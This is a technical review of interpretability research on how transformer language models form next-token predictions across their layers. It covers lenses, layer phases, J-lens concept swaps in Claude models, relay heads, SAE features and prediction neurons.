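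One-token answers appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, while the first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model may have to anticipate the rest of a longer answer before it can start. A simpler explanation is that tokenizers reserve single tokens for common words, so multi-token names are rarer and probably harder to recall. For wrong answers, the difference between one-token and longer answers disappeared, but later tokens of an answer still generally needed fewer layers than the first.

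### Three phases in the geometry of a lens

Lombardo and colleagues paid less attention to a lens's top tokens than to the correction it has to make. They wrote the corrected vector as $h_l + A_l h_l + b_l$, so that $A_l$ is zero if the layer already stores everything in its final form. For each layer, they took the $k$ directions to which $A_l$ responds most strongly, with $k$ between 5% and 15% of the vector's length. They then measured how well the space these directions span matches the one from the next layer:

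$$s_l = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{r=1}^{k} \cos \theta_r$$

The angles $\theta_r$ compare the two spaces one direction at a time, starting with the closest match. A score of 1 means the spaces are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

In all eight models, the score rose in the early layers, stayed high for a long stretch and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues named the three phases "Seeding Multiplexing", "Hoisting Overriding" and "Focal Convergence".

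| | Seeding | Hoisting | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 20% (± 7 points) | 59% (± 12) | 21% (± 9) |
| Trained lens ranks the final choice first | Rises from 20% to 35% of positions | Rises to about 56% | Continues to rise |
| Logit lens ranks it first | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |
| What layers add | New directions, until the vectors use about as many as they ever will | Updates spread over the most directions | Much larger updates along fewer directions |

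In the long middle phase, the trained lens recovers the final prediction at more than half of positions, while the logit lens recovers it at almost none. This is strong evidence that a prediction can be well advanced before the unembedding can decode it, and confirms the doubt about Lad and colleagues' midpoint. In the last phase, updates grow up to tenfold, and the MLP layers contribute more to them than attention does. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a similar result by Oskin, who found that the whole residual stream rotates almost rigidly from layer to layer and that the last few layers write the prediction onto the directions the unembedding uses.

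The number of phases is less certain than the overall trend. The method looks for one bend in each half of the curve, so it always finds two boundaries. The boundaries moved little when the researchers changed $k$, and curves with a single hump fitted the scores well. But the lens's hit rate rises smoothly through both boundaries.

The measure also depends on what the lens has to correct, which isn't the same as where the model keeps its prediction. Information already in its final form needs no correction, so it doesn't appear in $A_l$. Near the end of the model, little correction remains and $A_l$ is small. Its strongest directions may become less stable for that reason alone, which could explain some of the final fall in similarity. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they changed nothing inside the models.

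Another geometric measure gives a different turning point. According to Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, Emily Cheng and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the vectors vary in, allowing for curved surfaces. In five models whose vectors have about 4,000 entries, the estimates were only in the tens and peaked in the middle layers. At the peak, probes had more success with grammar and meaning and less with the surface form of the text. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text, and it came earlier in better models. Lombardo and colleagues' count of dimensions reaches its maximum at about 20% of depth and then stays roughly level. The two results needn't conflict, because Lombardo and colleagues count every straight direction that a curved surface passes through.

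### Where the boundaries fall

The proposed boundaries are easier to compare side by side.

| Source | Approximate relative depth | What changes there | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardo and colleagues | 20 | Lens directions stabilise | Geometry of a trained lens |
| Lad and colleagues | 50 | Logit-lens predictions begin to narrow | Logit lens and neuron counts |
| Gupta and colleagues | Within the first 50 | Valid options reach the top | Tuned lens and patching |
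| *MicroLens* | 65 | Later positions no longer need the country's name | Patching |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 79 | Lens directions turn towards the unembedding | Geometry of a trained lens |
| Lad and colleagues | 90 | Neurons that lower scores become dominant | Neuron counts |

The results agree best about the end of the model, where the prediction moves into the form that the unembedding uses. The reported starting points for this process, at 79% and 90% of the model's depth, are compatible because the two groups measured different parts of it and studied models of different sizes. The early boundary at 20% could match the end of detokenization, for which Lad and colleagues give no exact depth. Busigin and Pinter's finding that models combine the pieces of most split words within the first few layers is consistent with this.

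Lombardo and colleagues describe one long phase from about 20% to 79% of the model's depth, with no division at the midpoint. Their trained lens shows steady progress throughout this phase, so "feature engineering" and "prediction ensembling" may describe one gradual process that the logit lens can detect only in its second half. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the options do fall into place in about the first half of the layers, but exactly where depends on the task.

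Percentages of depth are also a poor way to compare models with different numbers of layers, because the phases don't grow in proportion. Lombardo and colleagues estimated how each phase grows as models get deeper. Of every ten extra layers in the Qwen2.5 family, about nine go to the middle phase, one to the first and none to the last. In OLMo 2, about six go to the middle phase, three to the first and one to the last. A final phase of six layers takes up 21% of a model with 28 layers but only 9% of one with 64, so "the last 20%" of one model may correspond to "the last 10%" of another. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose between candidates. Most of the extra layers do seem to belong to the middle phase, but that phase also includes fact retrieval and other work that the lens doesn't measure.

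Average accuracy can also rise smoothly across layers even if each prediction forms suddenly. If half of all tokens settled abruptly at layer 5 and the other half at layer 20, the average would rise in two steps. With many kinds of token, each settling at a different layer, the rise would look smooth. Gupta and colleagues' results for different parts of speech suggest that something like this happens.

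### Early-layer losses in training

Ordinary training gives a model no direct reason to have its prediction ready before the last layer, because the loss depends only on the final output. One can change this by adding a loss at earlier layers:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{l} \lambda_l \, \text{CE}(\text{prediction from } h_l,\ \text{next token})$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in next-token prediction, and $\lambda_l$ is the weight given to layer $l$. In ordinary training, every $\lambda_l$ except the last is zero.

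In *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026) compared the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned with losses at early layers. The team trained a linear map for each layer of both models to predict the next token through that model's frozen unembedding, and tested these maps on mathematics, code and reasoning problems.

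The version with early losses allowed better predictions from every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points, but at the last layer the original was equally good or better. Fine-tuning on more suitable text can't easily explain the advantage at intermediate layers, since it should have helped at the last layer too. The advantage extended to the tokens two and three places ahead, though it shrank with distance and disappeared at three places ahead in one of the code tests.

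The early layers of an ordinary model could therefore hold a better prediction than they do. Gupta and colleagues attribute the model's first guesses, which are common tokens, to a lack of context and stored knowledge in those layers. That lack results from ordinary training, not from a limit of the architecture. The late boundaries in the table could also move if developers trained models differently.

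Suleymanzade and colleagues also studied looped models, which pass each token's vector through the same block of layers several times and are usually trained with losses at earlier loops. On school mathematics problems, two models that normally run 32 loops predicted the same next token after one loop as after all 32 in 86–88% of cases. A third such model, Huginn 3.5B, did so in only 41% of cases.

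Agreement rose to 93–94% in the first two models and 70% in Huginn when the single loop could read the vectors that earlier tokens had after all 32 loops. A layer in an ordinary transformer can't do this, because it reads earlier tokens only at its own depth. Some of the delay in a prediction may therefore occur because earlier positions haven't been fully processed yet. Reading finished vectors doesn't always help. In Ouro 1.4B, which runs its whole stack of layers four times, agreement fell from 88% to 33%, and the first loop could use the finished vectors only after further training.

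## Middle-layer content that is not the next word

To continue "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, and it would make no sense as the next word. But the J-lens finds it in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so not everything in those layers is a candidate for the next token.

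Gurnee and colleagues found unspoken concepts like this one at relative depths of about 38 to 92. Below this range the J-lens readings are mostly noise, and above it they switch to the next token. The researchers set these boundaries mainly from statistics of the readings, including how long the same token stays on top across consecutive positions. Part of this persistence comes from the lens itself, because its averaging favours information that stays relevant for many tokens.

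Gurnee and colleagues ran one test of the lower boundary without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the vector at that position changed smoothly with the mixture. From a relative depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. Something in the model changes near this depth, but the test doesn't rule out nameable concepts in earlier layers.

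The boundary could also differ between models. *MicroLens* reports that in Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens at the name of a US city typically ranked the city's state among its top five tokens from layer 7 of 34, about 20% of the way through the model.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A reading alone doesn't show that the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, so Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". Let $v_s$ and $v_a$ be the J-lens directions for the two words at some layer. The swap finds the amounts of these directions, $c_s$ and $c_a$, that together best fit the vector $h$, and exchanges them:

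$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a$$

If the vector contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap removes four units of "spider", adds four of "ant", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When the researchers did this at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Later layers supplied the number of legs on an ant, whereas an edit that only pushed the model towards writing "ant" would have produced "ant".

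They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The same edit can also change the answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, argues that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

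However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about numbers. The swap failed most often when the original concept's J-lens direction was weak in the vector before the swap. The model may represent small numbers along other directions, or it may calculate with them without using these concepts.

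Other failures probably come from the lens's restriction to single tokens. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues derived a direction for the whole name from the model's vectors at the end of passages that lead up to it. When they swapped this direction for the "Beethoven" direction, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes similar swaps in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The swaps promoted the answer that fitted the new concept in 28–61% of trials.

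### Countries and capitals

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model takes two steps. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers the possibility that the directions for countries and capitals are linearly related:

$$u_{\text{Paris}} \approx u_{\text{France}} + d_{\text{capital}} \qquad u_{\text{Beijing}} \approx u_{\text{China}} + d_{\text{capital}}$$

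The difference between "Beijing" and "Paris" would then equal the difference between "China" and "France", so swapping the countries would be the same as swapping the answers. If asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne", add "capital city" from the question, and arrive at "Paris" without first identifying France.

If this fully explained the results, the two swaps should work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried both in different ranges of layers of Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, at the median, than swapping the answer. Nanda considers this a good reply to the objection. The objection may still apply to the easier questions in his own tests on Qwen, where swapping the answer worked better.

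A simple game gives cleaner evidence. The researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for these words changed the model's choice from A to B and from B to A. A linear relation between "switch" and "B" can't easily explain this, because "switch" leads to "B" only when the previous choice was A.

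Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a concept's effect depends on J-lens directions. For 90 two-step questions, they built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging the model's vectors over prompts that imply it in different ways. They then split each representation into a combination of 25 J-lens directions, called the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 10–15% of the variance.

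| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens readings held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept along J-lens directions. The large effects of J-lens directions are less surprising, since the lens selects directions by their average effect on the output. But this selection favours directions that make the model produce "China", which doesn't imply that they would also make it produce facts about China.

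### A planned rhyme and a sum in stages

When Sonnet 4.5 continued the line "The soldier marched into the night," it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. After Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

The new last word is weak evidence of planning, because the swap was also applied at the position that predicts it. The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence, since the model produced this word before it reached the rhyme. The example therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the represented word affects both the line's ending and the words that lead up to it. However, a single couplet doesn't show how often the model plans this way.

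Arithmetic allows a more exact test because the sequence of results is known. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers began to rise in the J-lens ranking at the final token after about the first third of the layers. The number 21 reached first place at a relative depth of about 71, and 42 reached it about eight points later. The final answer, 49, ranked first only in the last few layers.

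To check these depths without the lens, the researchers took the average vector for prompts where the first sum had some other value and subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21. They then added this difference to the vector at one layer at a time. The edit changed the answer to match the new value only around depth 71. The equivalent edit for 42 worked around depth 79, and the one for 49 only near the end. Nanda considers the agreement between the two methods strong evidence, but notes that the researchers sampled only some of the layers, so the stages may overlap more than they appear to in the lens readings.

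In Sonnet 4.5, they also swapped individual quantities in the same sum, using J-lens directions in the upper half of the model.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top answer |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | More likely, but 49 stayed on top |
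| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced. A general push towards a particular answer can't explain this, so the later layers must have continued the calculation using 63. The last row suggests that the first addition happens outside the J-space and that only its result appears there.

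### The same tests on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia did not replicate the rhyme and arithmetic results when they tested Qwen 3.6 27B. Ma and Rui found that Qwen3 models don't depend on the rhyme that probes can read at the end of the first line. If Qwen 3.6 works the same way, a lens may find no rhyme plan there because the model doesn't make one, rather than because of a mistake or a weaker model.

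Scores were also low for passages that suggest a concept without naming it. Nanda still counts this test as a success, because only one word counted as correct and related words ranked far above the rest. Swapping the item the model had chosen from a category, such as a sport, had a weak effect in the expected direction. The layers also fell into less distinct groups than in Claude, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle.

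Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the three researchers also found that the J-lens often showed these tokens on ambiguous text. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the phrase tokens appeared first, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers subtracted the directions for these phrases, the model was less likely to recognise puns, rhymes and other wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it listed the benefits of eggs instead of explaining the joke.

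The phrases could represent a step in which the model classifies the type of text in its input. But the steering tests used only two hand-picked prompts for each type of wordplay, and removing the directions had little effect.

### Readable but unused

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a readable concept always affects the output, using passages whose language was obvious but not stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question and compared the results across several tasks.

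| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in every task. When the language was swapped, the model's reports and inferences changed to match in almost every trial, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The J-lens readings alone would not have revealed this difference. Attention heads could still copy information about Spanish from the passage, which the swap left intact. The test therefore shows that fluent continuation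 doesn't need the label "Spanish" at the question, but the model may still use a similar representation elsewhere.

A test with line lengths avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. To break lines at a regular width, a model must track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, the J-lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. Numbers appeared once the researchers asked for the length of a line. The same swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65 and the first letter of the count from F to S.

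*MicroLens* describes a case in which a concept is readable at two positions but the model seems to use it at only one. In "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens found "Texas" at "Dallas" from layer 6 of Gemma 3 4B and at the final token from layer 23. Across 40 pairs of US states, swapping one state for the other at the city's name in layer 21 produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, but swapping at the final token did so in at most 8% at any layer. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the final token made the model answer "California", so the model apparently computes the capital from the state at the city's name.

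The results for cities outside the US are harder to interpret. At the final token, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases. The researchers attribute this to a memorised link between the city and the capital. But swapping the country at the city's name still changed the answer in 98% of pairs. If the model retrieved the capital directly from the city, swapping the country should have had little effect. A linear relation between the directions for countries and capitals could explain both results.

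An answer can also be readable long before the model writes it. *MicroLens* reports a test in which Gemma answered 400 questions step by step, 258 of them correctly. When Gemma was right, the J-lens ranked the answer first at some point before the reasoning began in 92% of questions about a single fact, 43% of questions combining two facts and 63% of questions requiring a series of deductions or updates. For plausible wrong answers, the figure was at most 5%. On puzzles about the order of several objects, however, the right answer appeared early in only 5% of cases. The researchers did not edit these early answers, so we don't know whether the written reasoning depended on them.

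### A small component with selective effects

The J-space component of a vector is small. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens directions are active at a typical position, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of them across all layers at any comma, and one or two in a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, the J-lens showed nearly all of them once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. The model therefore seems to represent the category through its members. When the list switched from animals to colours, a single colour word displaced most of the animals.

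Gurnee and colleagues tested what the component does by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept any direction for a token the model was already likely to write next, since removing it would damage the output directly. In the most extensive version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. When they did change, the model often lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or a botanist's nationality, and wrote a more generic continuation.

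| Little or no loss | Loss to well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | General knowledge questions (TriviaQA) |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | Two-step questions |
| Judging sentiment or grammaticality | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Summaries, translations and sonnets |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |

The tasks in the left column mostly require choosing from a few options or copying from the text. A damaged model might do better on such tasks regardless of what the researchers removed, so the task format could explain part of the contrast. The difference between MMLU and TriviaQA supports this explanation, since both test knowledge but only MMLU supplies the possible answers. The TriviaQA result also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of simple factual recall as independent of the J-space.

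School mathematics problems allow a better comparison, because the model can solve the same problems with or without writing out its steps. Removing the directions did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps. The written steps presumably stored intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in its vectors.

Removing a concept can also have different effects at different depths. The researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the "France" direction at depths of 38 to 54, the model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. At depths of 75 to 92, removal made "France" less likely in both tasks. The earlier layers seem to use the concept to determine how it should affect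 the answer, while the later ones seem to use it to prepare the word.

### Heads that relay concepts

Attention heads have to carry a concept to later positions before those positions can use it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in this by applying each head's value and output matrices to J-lens directions. They used the length of $W_O W_V v$ to measure how much a head amplifies a direction $v$ compared with random directions. They also checked whether the result still pointed more towards $v$ than towards the directions for other words. The top 1% of heads on both measures were mostly in the first half of the layer range from 38 to 92.

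The researchers then set the outputs of these heads to zero and compared the effects with those of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 J-lens tokens that remain, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate at which the model reports a planted concept | Falls from 54% to 9% | No reduction |

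For the last row, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, added a J-lens direction such as "lightning" to the user's message, and asked what it noticed. To answer, the model has to carry the concept from the message to its reply, so removing the relay heads should affect the answer. Removing them changed few ordinary predictions, probably because many of those depend on grammar and nearby words. The random heads matched the relay heads in number and layer but not necessarily in the size of their outputs, so the comparison may somewhat overstate how specialised the relay heads are.

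MLP layers in the same range also amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but they did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons any more than random ones.

### The workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace because of this wide access and limited capacity. In neuroscience, global workspace theory describes the brain as specialised processes that mostly run separately but can share information through a common channel of limited capacity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see clear functional parallels. The model can report what is in the J-space, use the same content for many tasks, and carry out routine processing without it.

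They also point out differences. The brain keeps information in the workspace active through feedback loops, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Later layers and newly written text may partly serve the same purpose as those loops. The brain's workspace probably relies on specialised neurons with long connections, while J-space directions share the same units as everything else in the vector. The theory also predicts that information either enters the workspace suddenly and completely or doesn't enter at all. Dehaene and Naccache think the experiment with mixed country names supports this for the model, but they don't yet consider it fully demonstrated.

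## Features that describe the coming token

The middle layers represent "spider" when the model is about to write "8", but other directions in the residual stream describe the next token itself. These directions can favour a single token or a class of tokens, such as capital cities or words that end in "-ing". If models determine the class before the token, class directions should appear in earlier layers than single-token directions. This is hard to test because a class is easier to decode than a token, even in a model that never represents classes.

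### One direction, many scores

When a layer adds a direction $d$ to the running vector, the direct effect on a token's logit depends on the dot product of $d$ with that token's unembedding vector, $u_w$, so a single addition changes all the logits at once. If $d$ has a large dot product with the unembedding vectors of capital cities and a small one with all others, adding it raises the logits of all the capitals together. The direction then represents "the next token is a capital", although no entry in the vocabulary has that meaning.

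In a toy model without normalisation, the first entry of each vector stands for capitals and the second for Texas. The text ends with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The layers have added three units of "say a capital" and three of "Texas".

| | Unembedding vector | From "say a capital", (3, 0) | From "Texas", (0, 3) | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 91% |
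| Houston | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Paris | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5% |
| France | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

With the "say a capital" feature alone, Austin and Paris would each have a 48% probability. The model selects Austin only when the features' contributions are added together, much as the attention heads in Pythia 2.8B select an attribute by adding support from two sources.

An MLP neuron can make the prediction more certain. Suppose a neuron adds the two entries, subtracts 4, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is 2 when both directions are present and 0 when only one is. If that output raises the score of Austin and no other token, Austin's probability rises to 99%, and we could call the neuron "say Austin".

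### Austin in an attribution graph

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built a simplified copy of the model in which 30 million learned features replace the MLP neurons. The copy reuses the attention patterns from the original run, and error terms add back what the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then traced which features fed which others and grouped related ones by hand.

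In the resulting graph, labels beginning with "say" mark features that push the model towards producing a word or a class of words. Two chains activated "say Austin". "Dallas" features activated it through "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated it through "say a capital". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer alongside the two-step route through "Texas".

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against the real model by suppressing one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its original strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other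 than a capital.

They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer.

The suppression results are more informative here than the swap, because a linear relation between places and their capitals could also explain the swap. When "Dallas" was suppressed, the model still predicted the right kind of word, so the kind of answer and the particular answer depend on partly separate features. The kind also comes first on this path, since "say a capital" can only influence "say Austin" from an earlier layer. But this is one prompt, and the researchers got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

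A study of rhyming helps distinguish features for a concept from features for saying it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. "Say rabbit" features became active only at the last position before the word. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

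### Input and output features

Labeling thousands of features by hand is impractical, so *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defines two scores that a program can compute. Both start from the feature's vector in the SAE's dictionary. The logit lens turns this vector into a list $\ell$ of the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

The input score measures whether these are also the tokens that activate the feature. From up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, Arad and colleagues took the most activating token of each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, then

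$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the listed tokens. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature present. They then took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's prediction. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, they computed

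$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtracted the value of $P$ without the intervention. Two features from Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, show the contrast. The last two rows describe how the model continued "She saw a".

| | Feature 9508, layer 8 | Feature 8827, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
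| Moderate steering | A teacher, with no mention of "primary" | A girl whose hair was a mess |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

Feature 9508 affects the output even though its output score is almost zero. It makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" often follows that word. An input feature can thus have a large effect on the output, but on tokens other than those listed for it.

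Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and Gemma 2 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of both models, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between, and the researchers suggest that features there play intermediate roles.

The definitions could account for part of that gap. Both scores rely on the logit lens, so a middle-layer feature could describe the coming token in coordinates that the unembedding doesn't decode. The output score is also lower for features that promote a class of words than for features that promote a single word. For any token near the top of the ranking, the first factor of $P$ is almost 1, so the score is close to the probability of the best token. A feature that divided all the probability equally among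 twenty capitals would score only 0.05. A "say a capital" feature could therefore look like neither an input feature nor an output feature.

The high input scores of early layers may also depend partly on the model. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the starting vector for "primary" already points towards the unembedding vector for "primary". In a model with separate matrices, the logit lens might not detect such a feature.

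A few features scored high on both measures. One in layer 18 had forms of "contact" on its list and was active on them. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses", which was also on the list, but near the bottom. Another feature, for forms of "have", made the model write "been". Such features seem to be input features whose lists include words that often follow the ones they are active on.

### Choosing features for steering

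Amplifying a feature may not make the model produce the feature's top tokens if those tokens show what the feature responds to. To test this, Arad and colleagues steered both models on 50 short prompts and counted how many of the top tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for unselected features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference.

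Depth explains some of the gain, because high output scores are concentrated in later layers. Features from roughly the last 40% of layers averaged about 0.8 without any selection. Selecting by output score within that group still raised the average to the same 1.1–1.4. The measure being averaged overlaps with the output score, since both count the same listed tokens. AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, gives a more independent test. It uses a language model to rate whether a text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction, and combines the three ratings into one score.

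| AxBench score, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, in Arad and colleagues' repetition | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selecting features improves the score two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the benchmark's published figures. The improvement was smaller relative to their own repetition of the benchmark, a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection brings SAE features close to methods that need labelled examples, but prompting the model for the concept still works about twice as well.

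### Prediction neurons

Individual neurons can also raise the scores of whole classes of tokens. The direct effect of a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ on the score of token $w$ is proportional to $e_w = u_w \cdot w_{\text{out}}$. For most neurons, these effects are spread over the vocabulary without a clear pattern. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small group of tokens and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a group.

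Two statistics identify them automatically. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the effects over the vocabulary,

$$\text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e_w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e_w - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$$

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and has no effect on the others, its effects have a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. If it lowers those 10 tokens instead, the kurtosis is the same but the skew is −9.8.

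Lad and colleagues applied this method to 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models and found that prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of depth. Their share of a layer's neurons reached nearly 15% in the Phi models, five to eight times as much as in GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already reported the same arrangement in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. As noted earlier, the measure can only detect neurons whose output already matches the unembedding.

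The pattern also seems to depend on where a model produces its output. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), most looped models have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in a final block that runs only once. Ouro repeats its whole stack, so its prediction and suppression neurons are in the repeated layers.

A neuron can promote a class of tokens that an earlier component identified. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares what neurons detect with what they write. Many neurons in early and middle layers write a direction similar to the one they detect, which could add related concepts. In the later-layer neurons of this type that the paper examined, the detected and written directions had the same meaning, so these neurons appear to strengthen a prediction that earlier layers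 had already made.

### The "-ing" test

GPT-2 has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, such as years. One explanation is that each neuron is unreliable on its own, so the model combines them. To test this, Lad and colleagues assembled 24-token texts, half of which were followed by a token ending in "-ing". They recorded the activations of 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons at the last token of each text, where the model predicts the next token. They then trained probes to tell the two groups of texts apart, first using one neuron at a time and then using the best few together.

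Every group of neurons was more accurate than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which came close to the model's accuracy, and some groups exceeded the model's accuracy. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons work as an ensemble.

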